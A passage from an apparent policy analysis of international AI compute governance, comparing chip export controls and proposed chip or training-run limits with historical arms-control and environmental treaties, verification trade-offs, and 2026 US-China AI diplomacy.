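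| Chinese companies' demand for foreign chips | Stays high despite the cost and legal risk | Falls as methods improve |

The evidence on the last row currently favours the first reading, since Chinese companies complain of shortages and have tried very hard to get foreign chips. This evidence is not decisive, because they may want the chips to serve customers rather than to train better models. Outsiders know too little about Chinese training runs to say much about the second and third rows.

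The November rule could become a test of the first row, but the effect may be hard to see. Suppose China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents and loses the 0.9 million it rents. If its training compute also falls by a third, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that its models would slip about two months further behind, which is less than the gap between the low and high ends of the UK institute's estimate. If China had also never had the smuggled chips, the extra lag would be about four months. The effect would become clearer only if the shortage lasted. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.6-fold a year. If China's stock stopped growing while American developers kept up that pace, China's lag should increase by four or five months each year.

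The test also can't start immediately. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, ending in February 2027, to obtain a licence, and BIS may grant some licences. Chips already in China will keep working. The result would be ambiguous if American companies slowed down for their own reasons or became better at stopping others from training on their models' outputs.

### What carries over to an agreed limit?

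Slow enforcement would be at least as damaging to an agreement. Each government would have to police its own companies, and officials in other countries could not tell whether a delay came from a dispute between departments or from cheating. The Commerce Department took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed, while a hidden facility with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in only a month.

An agreement would have a large advantage over the controls because the buyer's government would also have promised to stop smuggling. At present, a trader who brings an H100 into China breaks American law, but Beijing has no obligation to help catch him. If both governments tracked chips from the factory, a mismatch like the one in the Malaysian trade figures could lead to an inspection. Outsiders can now only estimate how many chips are smuggled, and the highest estimate is more than five times the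 lowest.

How much remote access would weaken an international agreement depends on what the agreement limits. If each state gets a quota of chips, the parties have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents from an American one counts toward the quota of China, Malaysia or the United States. A state could exceed its quota by renting abroad if chips were counted by location, but counting them by user would require the customer checks that BIS is only now introducing. ChinaTalk argues that, without such checks, the US government cannot know how China is using compute. If an agreement instead bans all training runs above some size in every member state, it matters much less who rents the chips, because inspectors would apply the same limit to every customer. Remote access would then be a serious problem only for chips in states outside the agreement.

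Companies would also design chips to fall just below any new threshold, as Nvidia did twice, so an agreement would need a quick way to revise its thresholds. BIS took a year to replace its first test, even though it could act alone. A body that needed the consent of both the United States and China might take much longer.

Other features of the controls result from one state denying chips to another. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS announced the November rule. A state that has accepted a limit on itself in exchange for a limit on its rival has less reason to retaliate.

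China may also have less reason to build a rival supply chain if an agreement guaranteed it access to chips within a limit. Its motive is strong now because American officials can cut off its chips whenever they choose. An agreement would probably not remove that motive entirely. Within a few years, China has seen the US government ban a chip, license it and threaten the data centres that rent it out, so it would still want its own factories in case the agreement collapsed.

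An agreed limit could still work if China makes its own advanced chips. Every advanced chip that Huawei makes undermines the export controls, because their purpose is to keep China short of such chips. Under an agreement, a Huawei chip would be no more of a problem than an Nvidia chip, provided that inspectors could count it as it left the factory. But inspectors would need access to Chinese chip plants, and the longer the export controls give China a reason to build these plants, the more there will be to inspect.

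## What happened when earlier treaties governed one part?

Older treaties are a better guide to an agreed limit than the export controls, because treaty members accepted restrictions on themselves, whereas under export controls one state denies an input to another. Five of these treaties controlled one part of a larger activity. Controls on nuclear material and on ozone-depleting chemicals achieved a great deal. Limits on battleships, nuclear tests and missile launchers mostly led states to shift their effort to whatever the treaty had left out.

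### Tracking the material, not the bomb

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Verification is narrower than that promise. Article III, as published by the IAEA, applies safeguards to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities". In practice, inspectors track uranium and plutonium. They don't try to control knowledge of how to design a bomb, and a state may enrich uranium as long as it declares the material and lets inspectors account for it.

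Baker (2023) explains this choice in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Making weapon-usable material is the hardest step in building a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare, and their radiation makes them easier to track. The IAEA estimates that one bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

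At declared plants, inspectors check the operator's records against the nuclear material on site. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers, which would expose a large theft from a few of them. They also measure a random sample precisely, to detect whether someone has taken a little from each. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, roughly the price of 4,800 H100s.

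Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Five of them had tested one before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and the other four never joined or, in North Korea's case, left. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Safeguards don't fully explain why there are fewer, since many states also had allies who promised to protect them. But Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under full safeguards.

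Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities in pursuit of a bomb while they were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors failed to notice. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to ones the inspectors were visiting. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to building a bomb only after a US-led coalition defeated it in 1991.

This was the nuclear equivalent of hidden capacity. The original safeguards covered declared facilities, and negotiators had assumed intelligence agencies would find any others. After Iraq, the IAEA and its members drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Baker knows of no major failure in a state that has accepted it. That is limited evidence, because Iran is the only state known to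 have pursued a weapons programme under the protocol. The IAEA also still depends on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

Even the inspection of declared material can break down. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it could not check Iran's stock, and on 30 July it told Iran that verification was overdue (IAEA, 2025). On 19 November its director general said that Iran still hadn't reported on the damaged facilities or the material in them. In the five months between the attacks and that statement, a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s could have completed five training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

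Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium work as well as they do because a state cannot build a nuclear weapon without one of them, even if it has a perfect design.

### Chemicals that anyone could measure

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited how much of certain ozone-depleting chemicals each country could produce and consume. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators or other products. People could keep using equipment that already contained CFCs, and factories could still use the chemicals as raw material for other products.

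The Montreal Protocol originally required members to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s. Members later agreed to end almost all of it, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Tightening the schedule for chemicals already on the treaty's list is fairly easy because members can do it by a vote that binds everyone, without national ratification. They have now phased out nearly 99 percent of the listed chemicals. A UN scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

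Several conditions helped the Montreal Protocol. Only a few chemical companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing access to them. A fund paid for much of the switch away from CFCs in developing countries. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

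The companies also found substitutes that kept refrigerators cold while doing far less damage to the ozone layer, so these strengthened the limit, whereas substitutes usually weaken a limit on an input. Hydrofluorocarbons, one family of these substitutes, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members had to amend the treaty to reduce them too.

Atmospheric measurements revealed the treaty's biggest known violation. Reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been close to zero since 2010, so its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the fall had slowed by about half. Annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. The next year, other scientists used measurements from South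 Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. They couldn't locate the rest, partly because many regions have no monitoring station nearby. Investigators from a campaign group also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. By 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

Nobody needed China's permission to discover this, which is a major advantage for a treaty. But the first public report came about six years after the increase began. Detection that slow is tolerable for a gas that does its damage over decades, but useless for a training run that takes a month. Training a model secretly also leaves nothing in the air for other countries to measure.

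### Battleships, bomb tests and warheads

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was meant to stop a race to build battleships and battlecruisers, which it called capital ships. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, with no limit on their number.

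The navies promptly built cruisers up to those limits. By 1930 the competition was serious enough that a second treaty, signed in London, capped the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan's next large cruisers had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre that still counted as "light", which it later replaced with 8-inch guns. Nvidia similarly designed the H800 to fall just outside the first chip controls.

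Only part of the competition shifted to cruisers, though. The London treaty allowed the three navies about 435,000 tons of 8-inch cruisers in total, less than a third of the 1,365,000 tons of capital ships that the Washington treaty allowed them. A cruiser was also no match for a battleship. The Washington limit stopped the most expensive part of the race for about 15 years, until Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936. Its more serious weakness appeared in the Second World War, when aircraft carriers, including some that the United States and Japan had converted from unfinished capital ships, replaced battleships as the most important warships. Even if an agreement counts the most valued item of its day, that item may matter much less 20 years later.

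The Partial Test Ban of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground. According to War on the Rocks, early that year the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to verify a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides didn't agree on a complete ban, so they excluded underground tests, which they couldn't verify from a distance.

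After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, testing moved underground. The United States carried out nearly 700 more tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500, about twice as many as the two had conducted before the treaty. The ban did little to slow the development of new weapons, because designers could learn most of what they needed from underground explosions. France and China didn't sign, and they continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the treaty did benefit public health. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, and fear of fallout was the main reason many people had wanted the treaty.

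The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. Each country could count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The agreement didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried, and engineers had recently learned to put several on one missile and aim them at different targets.

In 1970 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines, and nearly all of them could hit only one target each. By the late 1970s, 550 of the land-based missiles carried three warheads each, and 496 of the submarine-based missiles carried about ten each. The same 1,710 launchers could then hit about 7,300 targets, more than four times as many as before. The Soviet Union followed a few years later. By the mid-1980s it had fewer land-based missiles than in 1972, but they carried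 about 6,400 warheads.

Of these cases, SALT I is most like a cap on the number of chips. Both limit physical objects that outsiders can count, but the owner can get more out of each object without adding any. Later treaties did limit warheads, but this required inspections. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles while a soft cover hid the warheads' design.

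The test ban and SALT I both restricted what negotiators could observe from a distance, and the competition continued where they couldn't. Researchers recommend governing chips largely because chips are easier to observe than algorithms or data. That is a sensible reason, but it also suggests that states would put their effort into algorithms and data after signing.

### Missiles, microbes and computer clusters

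In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. They focus on two properties. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, they need closer monitoring to detect cheating. The other is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology may reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

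| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships: agreements monitored by national intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since the 1950s: a treaty without verification |

Soviet military missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT I limits became possible. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change mattered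 independently of improvements in satellites.

In biotechnology, by contrast, much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make biological weapons, and it is spread throughout an industry full of commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They also put cyber weapons, modern drones and recent space technology there, and found no agreement limiting any of the three.

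They expect AI to fall into the dead zone and predict "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control it. An outsider would have to look inside a military AI system to know its purpose, and AI is likely to have uses almost everywhere. Their evidence covers 29 episodes involving 24 technologies, which is broad for this field. But the ratings of the technologies are their own, and only five of the episodes fall in the dead zone.

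The prediction is about military uses of AI, so it doesn't settle whether states could limit chips. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left components such as microprocessors out of their data. They say that most of the excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They add that no international agreement has limited these technologies, but that states had little to gain from such limits.

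War on the Rocks places a large training cluster somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. Like a missile silo, a cluster is easy to see, but outsiders can't tell what it is for because it may serve commercial customers, researchers, spies and soldiers.

A duty to declare chips avoids part of this problem, because an unregistered cluster is a violation whatever it computes. The NPT likewise makes an undeclared enrichment plant a breach in itself, although a declared plant may be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. States rarely have an innocent reason to hide one. Registration makes violations easier to distinguish, but it doesn't reduce integration, because inspectors would still enter buildings where a state does many other things. That is one reason governments might refuse inspections.

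### How do chips and training runs score?

The five treaties suggest that control of one part is more likely to work if the danger depends on the controlled item and the item has no substitute. They also suggest that control is easier if few actors produce the item, outsiders can detect cheating without the cheater's help, and all the important states take part. The ratings in the table are judgements.

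| Controlled item | Necessary for the danger? | What could replace it? | Producers | Detection from outside | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Nothing | Few states | Poor for secret plants | Nearly universal |
| CFCs | Yes | Mostly much safer chemicals | Few companies | Good but slow | Universal |
| Capital ships | No | Cruisers and carriers | Five main navies | Good for type, poor for weight | All main navies until 1936 |
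| Atmospheric tests | No | Underground tests | Four states at the time | Good | France and China outside |
| Missile launchers | Yes, for missile attacks | More warheads per missile | Two main rivals | Good | Both rivals |
| AI chips | Yes, in large numbers for now | Better methods | Very few companies | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | No agreement yet |
| Training runs | Yes, for a new model | Distillation and more inference | Few at 10²⁷ FLOP, many more at 10²⁴ | Poor | No agreement yet |

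The greatest advantage of chips as a target for governance is that they have few producers. Belfield's comparison of suppliers showed that even the nuclear industry is less concentrated. Chips are also necessary in the way fissile material is, at least while dangerous systems need thousands of them. Detection is similar to the nuclear case too, because inspectors can count what a state declares but may miss a small secret site.

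Chips are much closer to missile launchers than to uranium when it comes to substitutes. Better methods let a developer do more with each chip, just as extra warheads let a general do more with each missile. These substitutes are harmful because they restore the dangerous capability. An AI equivalent of the new refrigerants that helped the Montreal Protocol would give people most of what they want from AI without the danger. Small specialised models might do this for some purposes, such as medical imaging, but a company that wants a general-purpose agent has no comparable safe replacement.

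Training runs are harder to detect than chips. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips as well, so a limit on training has most of the weaknesses of a limit on hardware, plus its own. Its one advantage is that it restricts something closer to the danger. Similarly, SALT I would have restrained the superpowers more if it had limited warheads as well as launchers.

Membership in the Secure Chips Agreement would depend on future politics, but older treaties offer some guidance. The CFC trade ban gave outsiders a reason to join, and access to chips could do the same for the Secure Chips Agreement. The test ban had no such incentive, and France and China stayed out without losing anything they needed.

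Five famous treaties are a small, non-random sample. Each also had causes that the table leaves out, such as the cost of battleships or the fear of nuclear war after the Cuban missile crisis. The scores can show which weaknesses to expect, but not how likely an agreement on chips is to succeed.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying nuclear verification to AI. He considers rules on large-scale training, verified through mechanisms built into the chips and backed by inspections. He argues that, with enough preparation, most foreseeable difficulties would be ones that negotiators overcame in the nuclear case. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based, so there is a precedent for requiring states to reveal the location of a data centre. He also estimates very roughly that inspecting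 chips would cost no more than nuclear safeguards do, assuming the rules cover only large data centres and can't be evaded by using consumer chips.

To prepare, Baker says, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to verify what chips have done without exposing secrets. That work is still unfinished. He says governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could expand later. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, although the report says its views don't necessarily represent the company's.

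The comparison is weakest on algorithmic progress, which has no close counterpart in fissile material. Critics of the IAEA's estimates say that a bomb may need only a half to an eighth as much material as the agency assumes, so after half a century of safeguards the dispute is over a factor of eight at most. If training methods improve 3x a year, the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of eight in about 23 months, and at 10x a year in 11 months. Multiple warheads, the fastest displacement among the five cases, took about seven years to make American launchers four times as effective. Better training methods would do the same for chips in 16 months at 3x a year.

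Modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than the equipment in use when the IAEA set its inspection schedule, and critics consider that schedule outdated. Inspectors may therefore have less time to catch a violation, but a bomb still needs kilograms of material. No comparable physical minimum is known for the compute needed to train the AI models that a training ceiling is meant to prevent.

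A thief can also copy a stolen AI model, but not stolen plutonium. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear negotiators had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so they didn't have to convince anyone that the danger was real.

Belfield admits that his nuclear-style proposals depend on frontier AI continuing to need ever more computing power. He says they would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, cites a precedent for most parts of its draft treaty. It says these precedents show that similar mechanisms are feasible, but don't guarantee that they would work for AI.

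Detection also doesn't guarantee a response. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that critics of the comparison often point to the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement. The agency can report a state to the UN Security Council, but other governments have to decide what to do. Early inspections in North Korea revealed that the government had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

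The nuclear system became strong gradually. Inspectors at first covered only research reactors, then all declared facilities in a state, and finally suspected secret ones. It took the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program to bring about the last step, about 25 years after full safeguards began. An AI agreement could also start with an incomplete system, but it would have much less time to fix it. If the computing power needed falls threefold each year, a six-year delay in closing the first serious gap would let a violator manage with less than a seven-hundredth of the original amount.

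## Would rival states accept a limit on one part?

Even if a limit would work technically, rival states will sign it only if each believes that inspections won't expose too many of its secrets and that the limit won't give the other side an advantage. Governing only one part of the AI value chain helps protect secrets, because inspectors need to see less. But it may make states more worried about losing an advantage, since the governed part could be the one where one side is strongest.

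### How much can a state safely reveal?

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to stop. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why rivals seldom do this. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help their own government in a war. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because without this risk a state could admit inspectors until nobody doubted its compliance.

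In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, the first state will keep to a deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. G is how much more the cheater gets from succeeding than from getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses once the other state finds out.

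Suppose λ is 10 percent, k is 1 and S is 20. An 11 percent chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating if success is worth 50, but the chance has to be 67 percent if success is worth 150.

This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, above which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. The problem disappears when a state's own spies and satellites are good enough, as they were for battleships and for the missile launchers in SALT I.

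Under the model, a very strict limit also seems to need closer monitoring than a looser one. Coe and Vaynman point out that it is easier to hold a state to a hundred nuclear weapons than to none, because a secret weapon matters less when everyone has many. Similarly, a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be worth much more if all other developers had stopped at 10²⁴ than if they had stopped at 10²⁶.

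Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The disputed sites included the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the offices of the security service that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping his opponents. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

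A state may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing this.

China could have a similar problem with chip inspections. Inspectors who recorded serial numbers in Chinese data centres would learn which chips smugglers had brought in, and American investigators could trace the sellers. Unless the United States dropped its export controls or agreed not to use this information, China would be helping to enforce rules it rejects.

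### Fewer sites and fewer secrets

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a small number of reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants, which are large and work slowly. To check the weapons ban, they might have to visit many military bases, because building a weapon is a quick, small-scale activity that a state can disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Checking the weapons ban with the same confidence would therefore expose many more secrets.

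An agreement on chips is more like the first ban, and a rule about military uses of AI is more like the second. But a narrow agreement requires fewer inspections only if its threshold is high, because there are far more small data centres than large ones. The MIRI draft governs few stages of the chain, but its limit of 16 H100s would still require inspectors to visit a very large number of buildings.

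How much an inspection reveals also depends on what else is in the building and how open the country is. Inspectors would learn less from a commercial data centre in a country with a free press, where much of the information is already public, than from a military one in a country that keeps most information secret. China would therefore probably give up more secrets than the United States under the same inspection rules.

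Negotiators have sometimes made inspections less revealing. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept them at their own plants either.

In the second round of talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders also concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Both sides signed the treaty in 1987, although American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

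### What a rival could learn from the records

An article in War on the Rocks warns that even if states only had to declare large training runs, a rival could learn a lot without entering sensitive buildings. Repeated reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records might show how reliable a country's computers are. The rival could combine this information with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and published papers to estimate when the next model will be ready or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. It could also keep the data and reanalyse it years later with better AI.

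Delaying the reports would hide some of this information but make the reports less useful. Developers benefit most from hiding their schedule while a training run is under way, which is also when the other side most needs a warning. If reports arrived two months late, a developer could start and finish a month-long run before anyone abroad heard about it.

War on the Rocks therefore requires "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore whatever else they see isn't enough. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory came close to separating the evidence in this way, but it only had to detect a simple fact about a physical object. The article concedes that nobody knows whether such a system would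 work for AI computing against a hostile state.

Simple rules, such as a chip registry, are easier to filter than licences for training. But even a perfect filter couldn't hide everything under a cap on chips, because the other side would have to know how many chips a state has, and that number is a large part of the state's capacity for military AI.

The information the filter hides also leaves some doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. Those checks would expose more secrets, so adding them to satisfy one side's sceptics could drive away the other side.

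### Bargaining before power shifts

A state that expects to become much weaker than its rival may prefer to act while it is still strong. The rival can promise to be generous later, but it will have little reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows, in a model where both sides know all the relevant facts, that such shifts never lead to war if states can negotiate over what determines their power. It gives the examples of states that create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes to avoid a preventive war.

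In a simple example, two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years. The stronger one has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now but only 30 percent next year, because its rival is about to gain a new source of power. The winner of a war now takes everything for both years, and each side loses 10 by fighting.

- War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10, or 130, to the stronger state.
- If it waits, its rival will offer it only as much as it could get from a war next year, which is 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20. Even if the rival gave it all 100 this year, it would have only 120, so it attacks.
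- Suppose the rival instead accepts a limit on its new source of power, so that the stronger state's chance next year is 50 percent. Waiting is then worth up to 140, and both can avoid the war.

The limit also helps the rival that accepts it. War now would be worth only 50 to the rival, but with the limit it can let the stronger state have 130 over the two years and keep 70. The same reasoning applies if the stronger state's alternative is sabotage or a costly emergency AI programme rather than war.

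In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a similar two-stage bargaining game in a laboratory. Participants fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller. This supports the basic idea, although a laboratory game can't show how governments would behave.

Harack and colleagues rely on Chadefaux's result when they recommend agreements about the "roots" of power. They also see a military advantage in keeping major AI development in large data centres at known locations. A state that left the agreement would expose its data centres to attack, but not the AI systems its armed forces already used. Because those systems could survive a first strike, each side would gain less by striking first.

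Chadefaux also argues that negotiations over power may fail because of third parties, domestic politics, or the difficulty of exchanging one source of power for another. All three apply to chips. A deal between the United States and China would depend on other countries that make or host chips. American companies would lobby against a deal that reduced their revenue, and President Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" rules but not ones that destroy trillions of dollars of value. A state also can't give up a chip's military potential while keeping its commercial value, because the same chip provides both.

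The assumption that both sides know the facts also fits AI poorly. Negotiators in the 1980s could estimate how another hundred missiles would change the balance of power, but nobody knows how much a training run ten times larger than today's would change it. Two governments could therefore disagree about which of them was giving up more.

### Why the leader might refuse

It is hard to design a chip limit that both the leader and the follower would consider fair. At the end of 2025, the five largest American cloud companies owned about 14.2 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies about 1.1 million. If each country were limited to 3 million, the American companies would have to give up 79 percent of their capacity, while China could keep everything it had, even counting smuggled and rented chips. If both instead cut their stocks by half, the American companies would still have 13 times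 China's capacity. Washington would probably reject the first rule and Beijing the second.

A ceiling on the size of training runs looks more equal, since the same limit applies to everyone and nobody has to scrap chips. American companies could no longer use their extra chips to train larger models, but they could still use them for experiments and for serving customers. The United States might therefore accept this more readily than an equal cap on chips. However, the inspections would have to be more intrusive.

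Recent statements suggest that the American government puts a high value on its lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We must stay ahead" after the November summit in Shenzhen, and President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence", according to Frudd (2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If Trump is right, the leading state would need a very large reward to accept a limit.

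The size of the American lead over China depends on whether one measures models or chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a finding that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March 2026. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Under a limit on chips, the United States would therefore give up its larger advantage.

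A leader still has a reason to negotiate early, because it can get better terms while it is ahead. But the follower then has a reason to wait. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a general tension between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best terms. It adds that how to enforce a deal becomes important only once both sides are open to one. If each government expects its position to improve, better verification technology won't get them to negotiate.

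### Who controls the chokepoint?

Concentrated supply makes a chip limit easier to enforce, but it also gives the supplier countries power over everyone else. A state that relied on imported chips would have to trust the suppliers to keep selling to it as long as it complied. The suppliers would not risk being cut off in the same way, because they could make their own chips.

Chinese scholars object to this kind of dependence. Fudan University's analysis says China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of its chip purchases as a substitute for fair market access, or to build important computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable or insecure. It adds that the American requirement to test H200s in the United States before shipping them to China increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. Accepting such terms could also mean recognising Washington's authority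 over the supply chain.

These objections would apply even more strongly to chips that stop working without a regularly renewed certificate, one of the main tools in Belfield's proposal. If an American company issued the certificates, the United States could switch off Chinese data centres. If both governments had to approve each renewal, either could switch off the other's data centres. A neutral agency could issue the certificates, but both sides would have to trust it with a large part of their economies.

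Chinese officials also oppose a supply chain limited to one group of countries. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in November that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that decoupling would raise costs and deprive foreign companies of a large market, and that China won't surrender control over critical technologies. These statements reject an American-led bloc, but they leave open whether China would accept an equal limit that it had helped to negotiate.

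China has its own chokepoint in minerals. According to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*, it does about 60 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of the processing, and makes 94 percent of permanent magnets. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in retaliation for chip controls. It has suspended some of its mineral controls until 10 January 2027. The United States has likewise suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms.

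This gives each side some protection if the other breaks a deal. It also leads governments to use chokepoints as bargaining tools in trade disputes, so they might relax or suspend a safety limit to win a concession on tariffs.

Importing states have different priorities. The Hindustan Times article says India will judge cooperation with the United States by whether partners get better access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure. Science and Technology Daily quotes an American think tank's finding that many middle powers are "joining everything" instead of choosing sides. This makes sense for a country that needs chips from one bloc and perhaps open models or minerals from the other. A chip agreement that only restricted these countries would have little appeal to them.

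Joining the supplier's group doesn't guarantee access either. Singapore signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November 2026. The next day, the Commerce Department announced chip rules that put Singapore on a list of five countries with a high risk of diversion.

### What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the second round never took place. In May 2026, the two presidents agreed to resume talks. After they met in Washington that September, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which commits them only to exchange views. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, apart from the American use of "super intelligence".

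The incident channel is more practical, but it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to VOA, the channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI.

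The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which President Xi spoke more generally of working together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". TechRadar says the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

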